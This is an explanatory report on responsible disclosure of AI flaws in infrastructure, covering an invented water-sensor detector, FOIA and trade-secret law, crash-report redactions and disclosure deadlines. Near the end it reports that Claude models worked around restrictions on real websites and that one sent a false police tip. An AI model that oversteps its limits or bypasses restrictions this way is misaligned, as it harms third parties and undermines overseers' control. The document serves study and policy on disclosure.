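The notice leaves out the recordings and the exact class of false reading, because operators can make all the recommended checks without them. It omits the test results because an attacker could use them to judge how reliable the method is. It also omits the name of the utility where the researcher found the flaw, since other utilities would do nothing differently if they knew it. Nobody has seen an attack, so the notice can't list technical signs of one and instead describes what staff might notice.

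Those omissions also limit the damage from a leak. If each of forty recipients has a 2% chance of leaking the notice, the same illustrative figure as before, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%. Anyone who obtained the notice would know which product and sensors to study but would still have to find readings that work.

#### The public notice

Six weeks later, 36 utilities have confirmed that they are making the checks. Four have not replied.

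> Water utilities use a product called TarnWatch to spot false or faulty sensor readings. Versions 4.0 to 4.2 can miss some false readings. If someone tampered with a plant's sensors, staff might take longer to notice a problem with water treatment. Of the 40 utilities that use these versions, 36 have confirmed that they now check the readings in other ways. Any other utility that uses these versions should call the number below. The weakness comes from how the AI model was trained, so similar products may share it. The vendor expects to release a retrained version this winter. We know of no attacks and no harm to drinking water.

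The researcher names the product mainly to reach the four utilities that have not replied. Naming it also warns other utilities not to buy the affected versions without extra checks in the months before the repair. If all forty had replied, the case for naming it immediately would be weaker. The private notice has already produced most of the increase in m, the rate of mitigation in the earlier a/(a+m) calculation.

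The public notice doesn't identify the type of sensor or describe the checks, because an attacker who knew both could try to alter the second instrument too. A utility can call to get the full sector notice, but the person answering must first confirm that the caller works there. The public notice also leaves out the names of the four utilities that haven't responded, because the names would show which plants may be unprotected. Their regulator should have this list and call each utility.

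The notice does not assure residents that their water is safe, because nobody has checked the four remaining plants. If one of them found that someone had tampered with its readings, its customers would need to know immediately about the tampering and which utility was affected.

An attack anywhere would also be a reason to publish the signs of an attack. If there is no attack, the researcher can describe the class of false reading once nearly all forty utilities have installed the retrained version. The recordings can stay with the vendor and independent testers, who will need them to check later versions.

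### Signs of a poor split

Someone judging a disclosure can often tell from the responses whether it held back too much:

- Operators write back to ask whether the flaw affects them, or what they should do.
- The missing detail is already in the vendor's manual or a public catalog.
- The person withholding a detail can't explain what an attacker would do with it.
- Nobody has decided what event would lead to its release.
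- The notice describes the software error but not what could happen to the water, the power or the patients.

Other signs suggest that a notice revealed too much:

- A reader who has the notice and the product can repeat the failure without doing any research.
- The notice contains a detail that no operator, buyer or researcher needs, perhaps because it shows how clever the finder was.
- The mitigation takes months to apply, but a competent attacker could work out the method from the notice in days.
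- After publication, attackers start using a detail that was not public anywhere else.

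## Testing claims of trade secrecy and protected information

A vendor that accepts the need for a public notice may still ask to remove the product's name, the failure rate or the cause. It will usually say that the detail would help attackers or competitors. Both claims can be true of the same detail, but each needs its own evidence. A working exploit endangers a water plant even if no competitor wants it, and a new training method may be worth millions to a competitor without being useful to an attacker.

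### A test for each reason

The same five questions apply to both claims, but good answers to them look different:

| Question | "This would help attackers" | "This would help competitors" |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | An attack becomes easier, or harder to notice | A rival saves money or wins business by using the information |
| To whom? | The operator and the people it serves | The company that owns the information |
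| By what route? | Steps from this detail to an attack, beyond what an attacker can already buy or look up | A use that a rival would make of this detail, beyond what it could learn by buying the product |
| For how long? | Until operators have a mitigation or retire the equipment | Until rivals catch up, or the company publishes the information itself |
| Would a narrower redaction do? | Remove the triggering input and keep the consequence | Remove the method or source code and keep the test result |

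Companies have some reason to cite security when their real concern is commercial, since security sounds more public-spirited. Suppose 40 water utilities use a detector called TarnWatch, and its vendor objects to naming the affected versions because attackers would know what to study. The objection is fair in the first weeks. If the vendor still objects after all 40 utilities have installed the retrained version, it is probably more worried about sales than about security.

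Sales lost because customers are unhappy about what a disclosure reveals are a real cost, but they usually don't count as competitive harm. In 1983 a US appeals court limited the term to harm from competitors using the information.

Conversely, a utility that fears an attack may call a document a trade secret because the law makes that easier to establish. Whoever judges the claim can ask the company for a separate reason for withholding each detail, and then ask whether it would still withhold the detail if that reason no longer applied.

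### Exemption 4 and Argus Leader

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so once a company has told an agency about a flaw, a journalist or a rival can ask for the report. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government.

From 1974, courts generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store received in food stamp payments. Under the new rule, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance that it will stay private. The Court did not decide whether that assurance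 is always necessary.

How a company treats its information therefore counts for a lot. In a 2025 case about federal oversight of Tesla, the requester lost, and the judge relied on a declaration about Tesla's practices from one of its engineering directors, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

Since 2016, an agency can withhold information under the exemption only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. It must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. In May 2026 an appeals court found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, should have released some documents with redactions instead of withholding them, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

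Agencies can invoke other exemptions to withhold information about their own AI. The tax service argued that an exemption for law enforcement methods covered much of the information in the "data cards" for its AI models. In October 2026, a judge granted its motion only in part, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

### CEII and PCII

Some infrastructure information has stronger protection under Exemption 3 of FOIA, which covers information that another federal statute keeps secret. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. An agency that relies on Exemption 3 does not have to show foreseeable harm, so the dispute is over whether the information falls within the category the statute protects.

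One such category is critical energy or electric infrastructure information (CEII). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) created it after the September 11 attacks, and Congress gave the electric part its own exemption in 2015. FERC's rules define CEII as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about infrastructure. The alarm thresholds of a grid operator's detector would probably qualify, but the fact that the operator uses AI probably would not. The 2015 law also requires FERC to separate CEII from the rest of a document where it can, and a designation expires after five years unless FERC renews it.

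People who need CEII can get it by signing a nondisclosure agreement and explaining their need, but this can be slow. The court opinion in *East Tennessee Group v. FERC* (2026), reproduced by Law.co, describes gas distributors who faced higher charges for a pipeline project. Their consultant asked FERC for the pipeline's flow diagrams in June 2023. FERC began the process of releasing them only in late May 2024, after it had approved the project and refused to reconsider. Once the distributors had the data, they declined several invitations to comment on it, and they lost their challenge in August 2026. An eleven-month delay, even if tolerable in a dispute over gas rates, would be too long for an operator deciding whether to switch off an AI feature.

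In June, ISO New England's *Joint Petition Improvements to Protections for CEII* (2026) asked FERC to strengthen protections for CEII, citing the president's new cyber strategy.

A 2002 law lets a company voluntarily give CISA information that is not customarily public about the security of infrastructure, and ask for it to be treated as protected critical infrastructure information (PCII). If CISA accepts, the submission is exempt from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. Regulators and people suing the company generally can't use it either.

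When a vendor files a report with CISA, the protection covers the report, not the underlying facts. A regulator can still demand those facts under its own powers, and a researcher who found the flaw independently can still publish it. A vendor that calls a flaw "protected" because it filed such a report therefore overstates the protection.

### Article 78 and the Trade Secrets Directive

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and the bodies that assess AI systems to keep confidential what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects public and national security interests, so a company may invoke both trade secrecy and security under the same article. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

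Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. A regulator that learns of a dangerous flaw in a grid product can still tell operators about it, and can usually do so without mentioning the source code.

Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016). These protect people who reveal a trade secret while exercising freedom of expression, or to protect a legitimate interest recognized by law. Another exception protects people who expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to serve the general public interest. It fits cases where a vendor hides a known danger better than cases where an honest vendor's model has an unexpected weakness.

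A researcher may not need an exception. Under Article 3 of the directive, it is lawful to learn a trade secret by testing a product that is on public sale or lawfully in the tester's possession, unless the tester has a valid duty not to. That duty usually comes from a contract, so it is worth reading the license terms carefully before testing.

### Redactions under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers to publish certain facts about new models. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

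The rule covers only the documents that SB 53 requires, so it would not reach a flaw report about one plant. The qualification about the reason for secrecy also gives a developer room to be vague. Even so, it is a good model for any redacted notice, because a reader can dispute a stated reason but can do little with a black rectangle. For TarnWatch, a note might read:

> We removed the description of the kind of false reading that the detector can miss, because an attacker could use it to choose readings that raise no alarm. The vendor and the water regulator have the full text. We will review this decision once 38 of the 40 utilities have installed the retrained version, or on June 1, whichever comes first.

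This note answers four of the five questions directly, and removing one detail resolves the fifth. The vendor would need a second note if it also wanted to hide its training method from competitors.

### FERC, NERC and the names of utilities

When a utility breaks the mandatory security rules for the US power grid, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC. From 2010, NERC left the utilities' names out of the public versions and asked FERC to treat the sensitive parts as protected infrastructure information (CEII). According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), FERC's staff did not assess any of those requests until 2018, when someone asked for a utility's name under FOIA, so the information was withheld for up to eight years without review.

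Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, made the 2018 request. His *FOIA Lawsuit and CIP Violation Database* records his requests. FERC refused in May but released the utility's name that August after he appealed, and more requests followed. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, faced a $2.7 million penalty.

In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise (FERC, 2019). Each notice would have a public cover letter naming the utility, the rules it broke and the penalty, and a private attachment describing the violation, the repair and any remaining weakness. A similar split between public and restricted details suits a flaw report.

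Five trade groups representing private and public power utilities objected, saying in joint comments that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", Utility Dive reported. Consumer advocates, state representatives and members of the public wanted more openness. Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, which campaigns on grid security, told S&P Global (2020) that foreign adversaries already knew the grid's weaknesses.

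In September 2020, FERC and NERC staff reversed their position. FERC would treat the entire notices as CEII, and NERC would stop publishing even the redacted versions.

Mabee had meanwhile sued FERC. By his count, the agency had released 141 names and refused 1,349 by March 2024. He was still arguing the case in January 2025, when *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025) pointed out that NERC's website lists all 1,744 organizations registered in the bulk power system, with their functions, and an attacker could use that list to start choosing a target.

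The registry is only a partial answer, because it shows who runs the grid but not which operators have been careless, as a list of violators would. Linking a violator's name to the rule it broke could also help an attacker while the weakness remains. The age of the violations is a better argument for disclosure. *Plaintiff Reply* (2022), a brief in the same case, put the most recent violation in July 2019, more than three years earlier, and described the problems as long since mitigated.

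The security claim therefore seems reasonable for a recent violation and weak for one the utility repaired years ago. A narrower rule would have delayed the cover letter until NERC had verified the repair. The decision to stop posting redacted notices is the hardest to defend, because those notices already omitted the utility's name.

Utilities may also have worried that publicity would discourage them from reporting their own violations, but that concern is separate from the danger of an attack.

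The public still gets some of the lessons. In October 2025, FERC's staff published a report on common risks, based on security audits that remain private, according to Troutman Energy Report.

### Tesla's crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers robotaxis as well as driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. Each report contains a narrative, a short account of what happened.

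For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to redact all its crash narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and others published theirs. In court in 2025, Tesla defended withholding crash data by arguing that competitors could use it to learn from Tesla's progress without paying for the same experience, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*.

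The *Washington Post* had sued NHTSA for records on driver assistance. On March 25, 2026 the judge ruled partly for each side, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*:

- NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and its hardware and software versions.
- It had not yet justified withholding the conditions in which Tesla's systems are designed to work.
- It had wrongly redacted information from other manufacturers, because their requests for confidentiality did not by themselves prove that they kept it private.
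- It needed to say more about drivers' privacy before withholding crash locations.

The *Post* argued that Tesla owners can see individual data points in their cars and phone apps, but the judge was not persuaded that this made the combined data public. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge also expected that releasing the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm.

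In May, Tesla published the narratives of all 17 robotaxi crashes anyway. The crashes took place in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, with a safety monitor in each car. Thirteen caused only property damage, and one person needed hospital treatment. In several, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator took control of a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade.

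A competitor would probably gain little from reading that a truck rear-ended a car at a stop sign. But the public learned something useful. Secrecy had hidden facts in Tesla's favor as well as embarrassing ones, so critics could not previously tell these crashes from software failures.

Software versions are a harder case. A rival could use them to track how quickly Tesla improves, but researchers need the same information to judge whether an update fixed a problem. Delaying disclosure might protect much of the commercial value while still letting researchers check the fixes later.

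In a December 2025 letter about a separate NHTSA investigation, Tesla requested confidentiality "in perpetuity", rather than a delay, for everything it had marked. It also argued that the whole submission should be protected partly because the full vehicle identification numbers in the files could identify people. Tesla had made the same argument a month earlier, in an audit of its late crash reports. NHTSA already protects the last six digits of such numbers, so the privacy concern justifies redacting only those digits, and Tesla would need other grounds for withholding the rest of the file.

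As of late 2026, Tesla's robotaxi narratives are still public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, in which a car with two riders hit a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour.

Driver-assistance reports are still mostly redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes with Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another death, in New Jersey. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted its data.

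Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the redacted entries to news stories about fatal accidents. This can identify the place and the victim, but not what the software did, which is what matters for safety.

### Waymo and California's motor vehicle department

In January 2022 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law, and the DMV first let Waymo redact it. After the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo it would release the full text unless a court ordered otherwise.

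The disputed passages covered how the cars handle certain conditions, when they return control to a human, when remote staff step in, and how the company responds to collisions. Waymo called these trade secrets and said disclosure would discourage companies from being open with regulators. That February the court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret.

Disclosure could plausibly have hurt Waymo's competitive position, since a rival could copy working procedures that took years to develop. But some of the same passages would help residents judge the service. A narrower redaction might have removed the rules Waymo's software uses to decide when to call for help and left in what the company promises to do after a collision.

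The DMV had the unredacted application throughout, so the secrecy did not stop it from judging whether the cars were safe. Cruise's case the following year was worse in this respect, because Cruise kept information from regulators.

The procedure was sensible too, because it made the company that wanted secrecy responsible for going to court. It works less well when the requester is one person and the company has a large legal department.

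### Contracts that silence operators

A contract with an AI vendor may prevent an operator from warning anyone about a flaw it knows of in the vendor's AI. There seems to be no well-documented case of this at a power or water utility, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such a contract would probably also keep the dispute secret.

The closest documented example comes from hospital software. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine warned that vendors' contracts discouraged hospitals from sharing information about safety problems in electronic health records. In 2015 Politico examined contracts from public hospitals and found broad confidentiality clauses. Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which bars vendors that want federal certification for their health records software from restricting what users say about its security or usability.

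Electricity and water have no general equivalent, so operators in those sectors have to negotiate one. A purchase contract could let the operator report safety and security flaws to its regulator, its sector sharing group and other customers without asking the vendor first. The vendor could fairly ask the operator to give it a few days' notice before warning other customers, and to leave out source code. The vendor has a much weaker case for having a say in what the operator tells a regulator.

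### What regulators can still see

None of these rules requires a company to withhold information from regulators, and some protect disclosure to them. Under a 2016 US law, a person who reveals a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from trade secret liability. That protection may not cover disclosure of a flaw that breaks no law.

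Regulators can act on reports that the public sees only in part. By September 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they occurred (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In September 2026, it opened another audit, of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA estimates that this audit covers 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

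Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions about the Cybercab that autumn, but the public version of its answers contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA can still judge the car, but outsiders can't check how well it does so, and passengers can't learn even the general basis for Tesla's claim that the car meets federal safety standards.

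Regulators can also lose the ability to publish by granting confidentiality too readily. In the *Post*'s case, the judge counted NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests as a reason Tesla could expect secrecy. An agency that may later need to warn the public should therefore say so when it accepts the information, and should make the company justify each redaction instead of treating the whole file as confidential.

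## Setting the publication date and settling disputes over it

A vendor that loses the argument over what to publish can still ask for more time before publication. The request may be fair, since a rushed repair can shut down a plant. But if the vendor can always get another month, it never has to finish the repair, and operators stay exposed without knowing it. A deadline gives the vendor a known period to work in and prevents it from delaying the repair indefinitely.

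Deadlines work only if vendors expect finders to keep them. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that finds flaws in widely used software, gave each vendor the publication date in its first message, which left little to negotiate later.

### Current deadlines

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero allows 90 days, but Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13 that this would fall to 60 and then 30. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, shortens the deadlines for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed period.

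| Finder | From report to publication | After a patch | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No separate rule | Probably sooner |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | No extra wait | A separate Google policy applies |
| Anthropic | 90 days for reports made in 2026; from January 1, 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | Full technical details 30 days later (45 under the old policy) | 7 days |
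| OpenAI | Usually when the vendor consents | No separate rule | May publish without consent |

These policies cover flaws in software. Someone who has found a weakness that a model learned can use the same deadlines, but has to decide separately what operators should have done by the publication date.

Strict publication dates cause disputes. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* mentions the dispute in its coverage of flaws found by AI.

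Project Zero has now dropped its grace period. Silvanovich explains that the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't negotiate over each one. The team will still track whether vendors fix flaws, but this won't change the publication date. The new rule takes little effort to apply and leaves little room for dispute. However, it makes no allowance for products that take longer to update, so a pump controller gets the same treatment as a browser that updates itself overnight.

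#### Announcing early that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline about a week after reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). A typical entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks that was reported on October 30, 2026 and is due for publication on January 28, 2027. Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

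An early announcement lets customers ask the vendor about a fix and makes it awkward for anyone to let the date slip. Attackers also learn from it that a search will succeed. This matters little for macOS, which contains an enormous amount of code, but would matter much more for TarnWatch, the invented detector that forty water utilities use, because an attacker would have only one small product to study. For a niche industrial product, the early notice should probably go to the sector sharing group rather than the public.

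### Why deadlines became shorter in 2026

Silvanovich gives two main reasons. The first is that several people, including attackers, are now more likely to find the same flaw. The second is that once a patch is out, attackers can use AI to work out what it fixes so quickly that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* likewise describes turning a patch into an exploit as the kind of mechanical analysis that models do best.

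Project Zero has stopped waiting after a patch to publish details, because it thinks silence then gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days before publishing full details. Both positions are defensible for office software, but Anthropic's seems safer for plants, because a full explanation may still help less skilled attackers while many sites are waiting to install the patch.

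The effect of rediscovery is easier to see with numbers. If outsiders find a secret flaw at a constant rate λ per month, the chance that at least one finds it during an embargo of D months is 1 − e^(−λD). In this table, 1.5% a month is close to the Harvard estimate from 2017, and 10% is the invented rate from the earlier calculation of attack and repair:

| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery at 1.5% a month | At 10% a month |
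|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5% | 10% |
| 45 days | 2% | 14% |
| 90 days | 4% | 26% |
| Nine months | 13% | 59% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 gains very little at the old rate of rediscovery, but avoids a real danger at the higher one. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes one example, a critical flaw in PHP, which runs many websites. The security firm Calif found the flaw with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently.

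Shorter deadlines alone don't get flaws fixed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so the number without a known patch doesn't show how many missed a deadline, but maintainers clearly have far more reports than fixes.

Anthropic has also let its own deadlines pass. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still unpublished. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. Waiting may have been right in each case, but vendors will stop planning around a finder's deadlines if it often misses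 them.

### The operators' case for longer embargoes

If a plant installs patches once a year, a 30-day rule could make a working attack method public ten or eleven months before the next planned shutdown. CERT/CC argues that even 45 days can be tough for a large organization and that a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem".

Vendors raised related objections when Google consulted them. They said an immediate cut would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair processes. They also said vendors might fix the flaws with the strictest deadlines first, even if others were more dangerous, or decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich says these concerns led Google to phase in the change.

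Both companies allow exceptions for hard cases. Google made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that became public in January 2018, about seven months after Google reported them. Anthropic says people can't always repair critical infrastructure software in 30 or 45 days, and promises to agree on a timetable with the vendor. Operators would do well to ask to join that discussion, because the vendor may not know when each plant can shut down.

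The operators' case for waiting holds only if someone uses the time to protect the affected sites. CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own. An operator that nobody has told about the flaw is no safer after nine months than after one. A finder who grants an extension should therefore ask for evidence of progress, such as the number of sites that have applied a mitigation since the last extension.

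Setting two publication dates works better for OT. The deadline for a notice with the mitigation can be about as short as the new software deadlines, because operators can check a second instrument without a shutdown. The date for technical details can follow the maintenance calendar. The early notice alerts attackers that a flaw exists, so this arrangement works badly if the mitigation takes months.

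Severity is a poor basis for choosing between a long and a short disclosure period. Silvanovich rejects it because a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Severity does change how much harm they could do, but the possibility of a blackout is a reason both to warn operators sooner and to keep the method secret for longer.

### When the usual deadline does not fit

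#### An attack during the embargo

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days to patch or mitigate a flaw that attackers are already using, with another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. A plant may not be able to wait a week for advice as simple as disconnecting a controller. The finder and vendor should send that advice to known operators the same day, and publish it as soon as it is clear that private channels will miss some of them.

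#### A flaw that retraining cannot remove

If no patch will ever exist, the finder can set the publication date at the start, allowing the time operators need to apply the mitigation plus a short margin. For TarnWatch, applying the mitigation took six weeks, although retraining would take nine months. CERT/CC extends its schedule for flaws that require changes to a standard, which committees do eventually make. A vendor might ask for the same treatment for prompt injection, but the comparison is weak because prompt injection may never be solved and the extension might never end.

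#### A vendor that is silent or gone

From January, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, and the original deadline will still apply. OpenAI may publish if a vendor is unreachable or unlikely to take appropriate action. CISA's 45-day limit for unresponsive vendors is a reasonable default for someone without their own policy.

If the vendor has gone out of business, there is nobody to wait for, so the embargo makes sense only while a coordinator looks for the product's users. After that, the notice should advise the remaining users to isolate or replace the equipment.

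#### One flaw in many products

When a flaw affects many products, the first vendor to release a patch exposes the customers of all the others. OpenAI has proposed a procedure for such cases, based on two months of work on PHP. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, it has five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
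2. Affected organizations get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to older versions.
3. Governments join. For PHP these included CISA and international partners.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The maintainers decide which organizations learn about a flaw before publication. They consider whether an organization protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They reconsider the publication date if someone exploits the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals it or if stalled repairs increase the danger. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long the embargo should last.

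Infrastructure operators often learn of a vulnerability too late under this plan. A utility that needs six weeks to change its procedures should learn of it in the second stage rather than the fourth. CERT/CC already shares details before publication with critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk, if it has a trusted relationship with them. VulnCheck's policy allows it to give details to its own customers while the vendor works on a patch, but a small water utility is unlikely to be a customer.

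All vendors should share one publication date, and a slow vendor shouldn't be able to block it. If most exposed sites have a mitigation, the notice can go out with a list of products that still lack a patch.

### Review dates for withheld details

The public notice rarely settles what happens to the details left out of it. Each of these needs an event that triggers a review and a calendar date in case the event never happens. No law sets the dates below, and a finder can adjust them to the plant's maintenance schedule:

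| Withheld or restricted detail | Review after this event | Review anyway by |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Most known users have a mitigation | 45 days after the first report |
| Signs of attack | The first confirmed attack | Three months after the sector notice |
| Full description of the cause | The vendor releases a repaired version | Six months after the public notice |
| Triggering input | Nearly all sites have the repair, or the input appears elsewhere | One year after the public notice, then every year |
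| Name of the site | Harm to the public, or a regulator confirms the repair | One year after the first report |

At the review, anyone who wants to keep a detail secret should have to give a reason that still applies. If nobody does, a withheld detail can go to operators and researchers, and a restricted one can become public. A working exploit is an exception, since it may never be useful to the public.

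### Anthropic's two-month delay

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. This happened during tests and the company's own use of the models. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

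In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Their complaint seems fair, because none of the usual reasons for an embargo applied. The police did not need a patch, and telling them privately would not have helped an attacker. The tip could have wasted time on a murder case or brought suspicion on an innocent person if a detective had believed it. A short message with the time and text of the submission would have let the police discard it. Anthropic could then have kept investigating its other cases before publishing anything.

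Part of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, and no disclosure deadline covers that part. An operator whose AI assistant can send work orders or messages needs to check regularly what the assistant has sent. Otherwise, the 24 hours allowed for reporting might not begin for two months.

### Three court cases

Vendors and operators have sometimes asked courts to stop publication. Three well-known cases concern transit cards and car keys, which, like plant controllers, are physical products that take years to replace.

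#### NXP v. Radboud University

In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke the security of the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in Dutch and London travel cards and in many building passes. They warned the Dutch government and the chip's maker, NXP, in March, and planned to publish an article in October. NXP sued to stop the article, but in July a court in Arnhem refused to block it. The court gave weight to freedom of expression and reasoned that any damage would come from flaws in the chip NXP had sold.

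The paper appeared in October as planned. That gave the operators about seven months to prepare, which was enough time to add other checks but not to replace every card.

#### MBTA v. Anderson

That August, three MIT students planned to describe flaws in Boston's subway tickets at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) met with them less than a week before the talk, then sued. A federal judge ordered them not to reveal the flaws for ten days, so they canceled the talk.

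The order came too late to keep the findings secret, because the conference had already handed out the slides on a CD. The MBTA also made the students' confidential report public by attaching it to its own court filing. On August 19 another judge refused to extend the order, because the anti-hacking law the MBTA relied on probably did not cover a talk. The students later agreed to help the MBTA improve its system. If they had given the MBTA a few months' notice, the two sides might have reached the same result without a lawsuit.

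#### Volkswagen v. Garcia

Flavio Garcia, one of the Radboud researchers, had moved to the University of Birmingham by 2013. He and two colleagues planned to publish a conference paper on weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, which stops a car from starting without its own key. They had told the chip's maker of the weaknesses about nine months before the conference. Volkswagen sued in London, and in June the High Court temporarily barred the researchers from publishing the secret algorithm.

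The judge was troubled that the researchers had extracted the algorithm from software sold online, whose makers had probably obtained it improperly. Volkswagen would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused to leave it out. After a settlement, they published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The software had been available since 2009, so a determined thief could have extracted the algorithm at any time during the two-year ban.

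Three rulings from three legal systems are too few to establish a general rule, but a finder is probably in a stronger position if they tested a lawfully obtained product, gave the vendor months of notice and considered a narrow redaction. A vendor that sues draws attention to the flaw and may put its details on the public record.

### Safe harbor for researchers

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who look for flaws in good faith. Without one, a vendor that dislikes a publication date can threaten to sue, and a researcher with no legal department may give in even if the threat is weak.

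Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A separate copyright law bars bypassing digital locks on software. It has a temporary exemption for security research, which comes up for renewal every three years. Comments on the latest renewal requests were due on September 28, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

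Vendors can also make their own promises. In sample wording from CISA and its partners, the vendor treats research that follows its policy as authorized, agrees not to sue, and says it will make the authorization known if someone else sues.

#### AI flaws that are not security bugs

These protections become uncertain when an AI system fails without anyone breaking its security. The Justice Department's policy covers testing for security flaws, and that may not include testing whether a forecast fails after a blackout or a rationing program treats poor districts unfairly. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful AI outputs, partly because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms of use.

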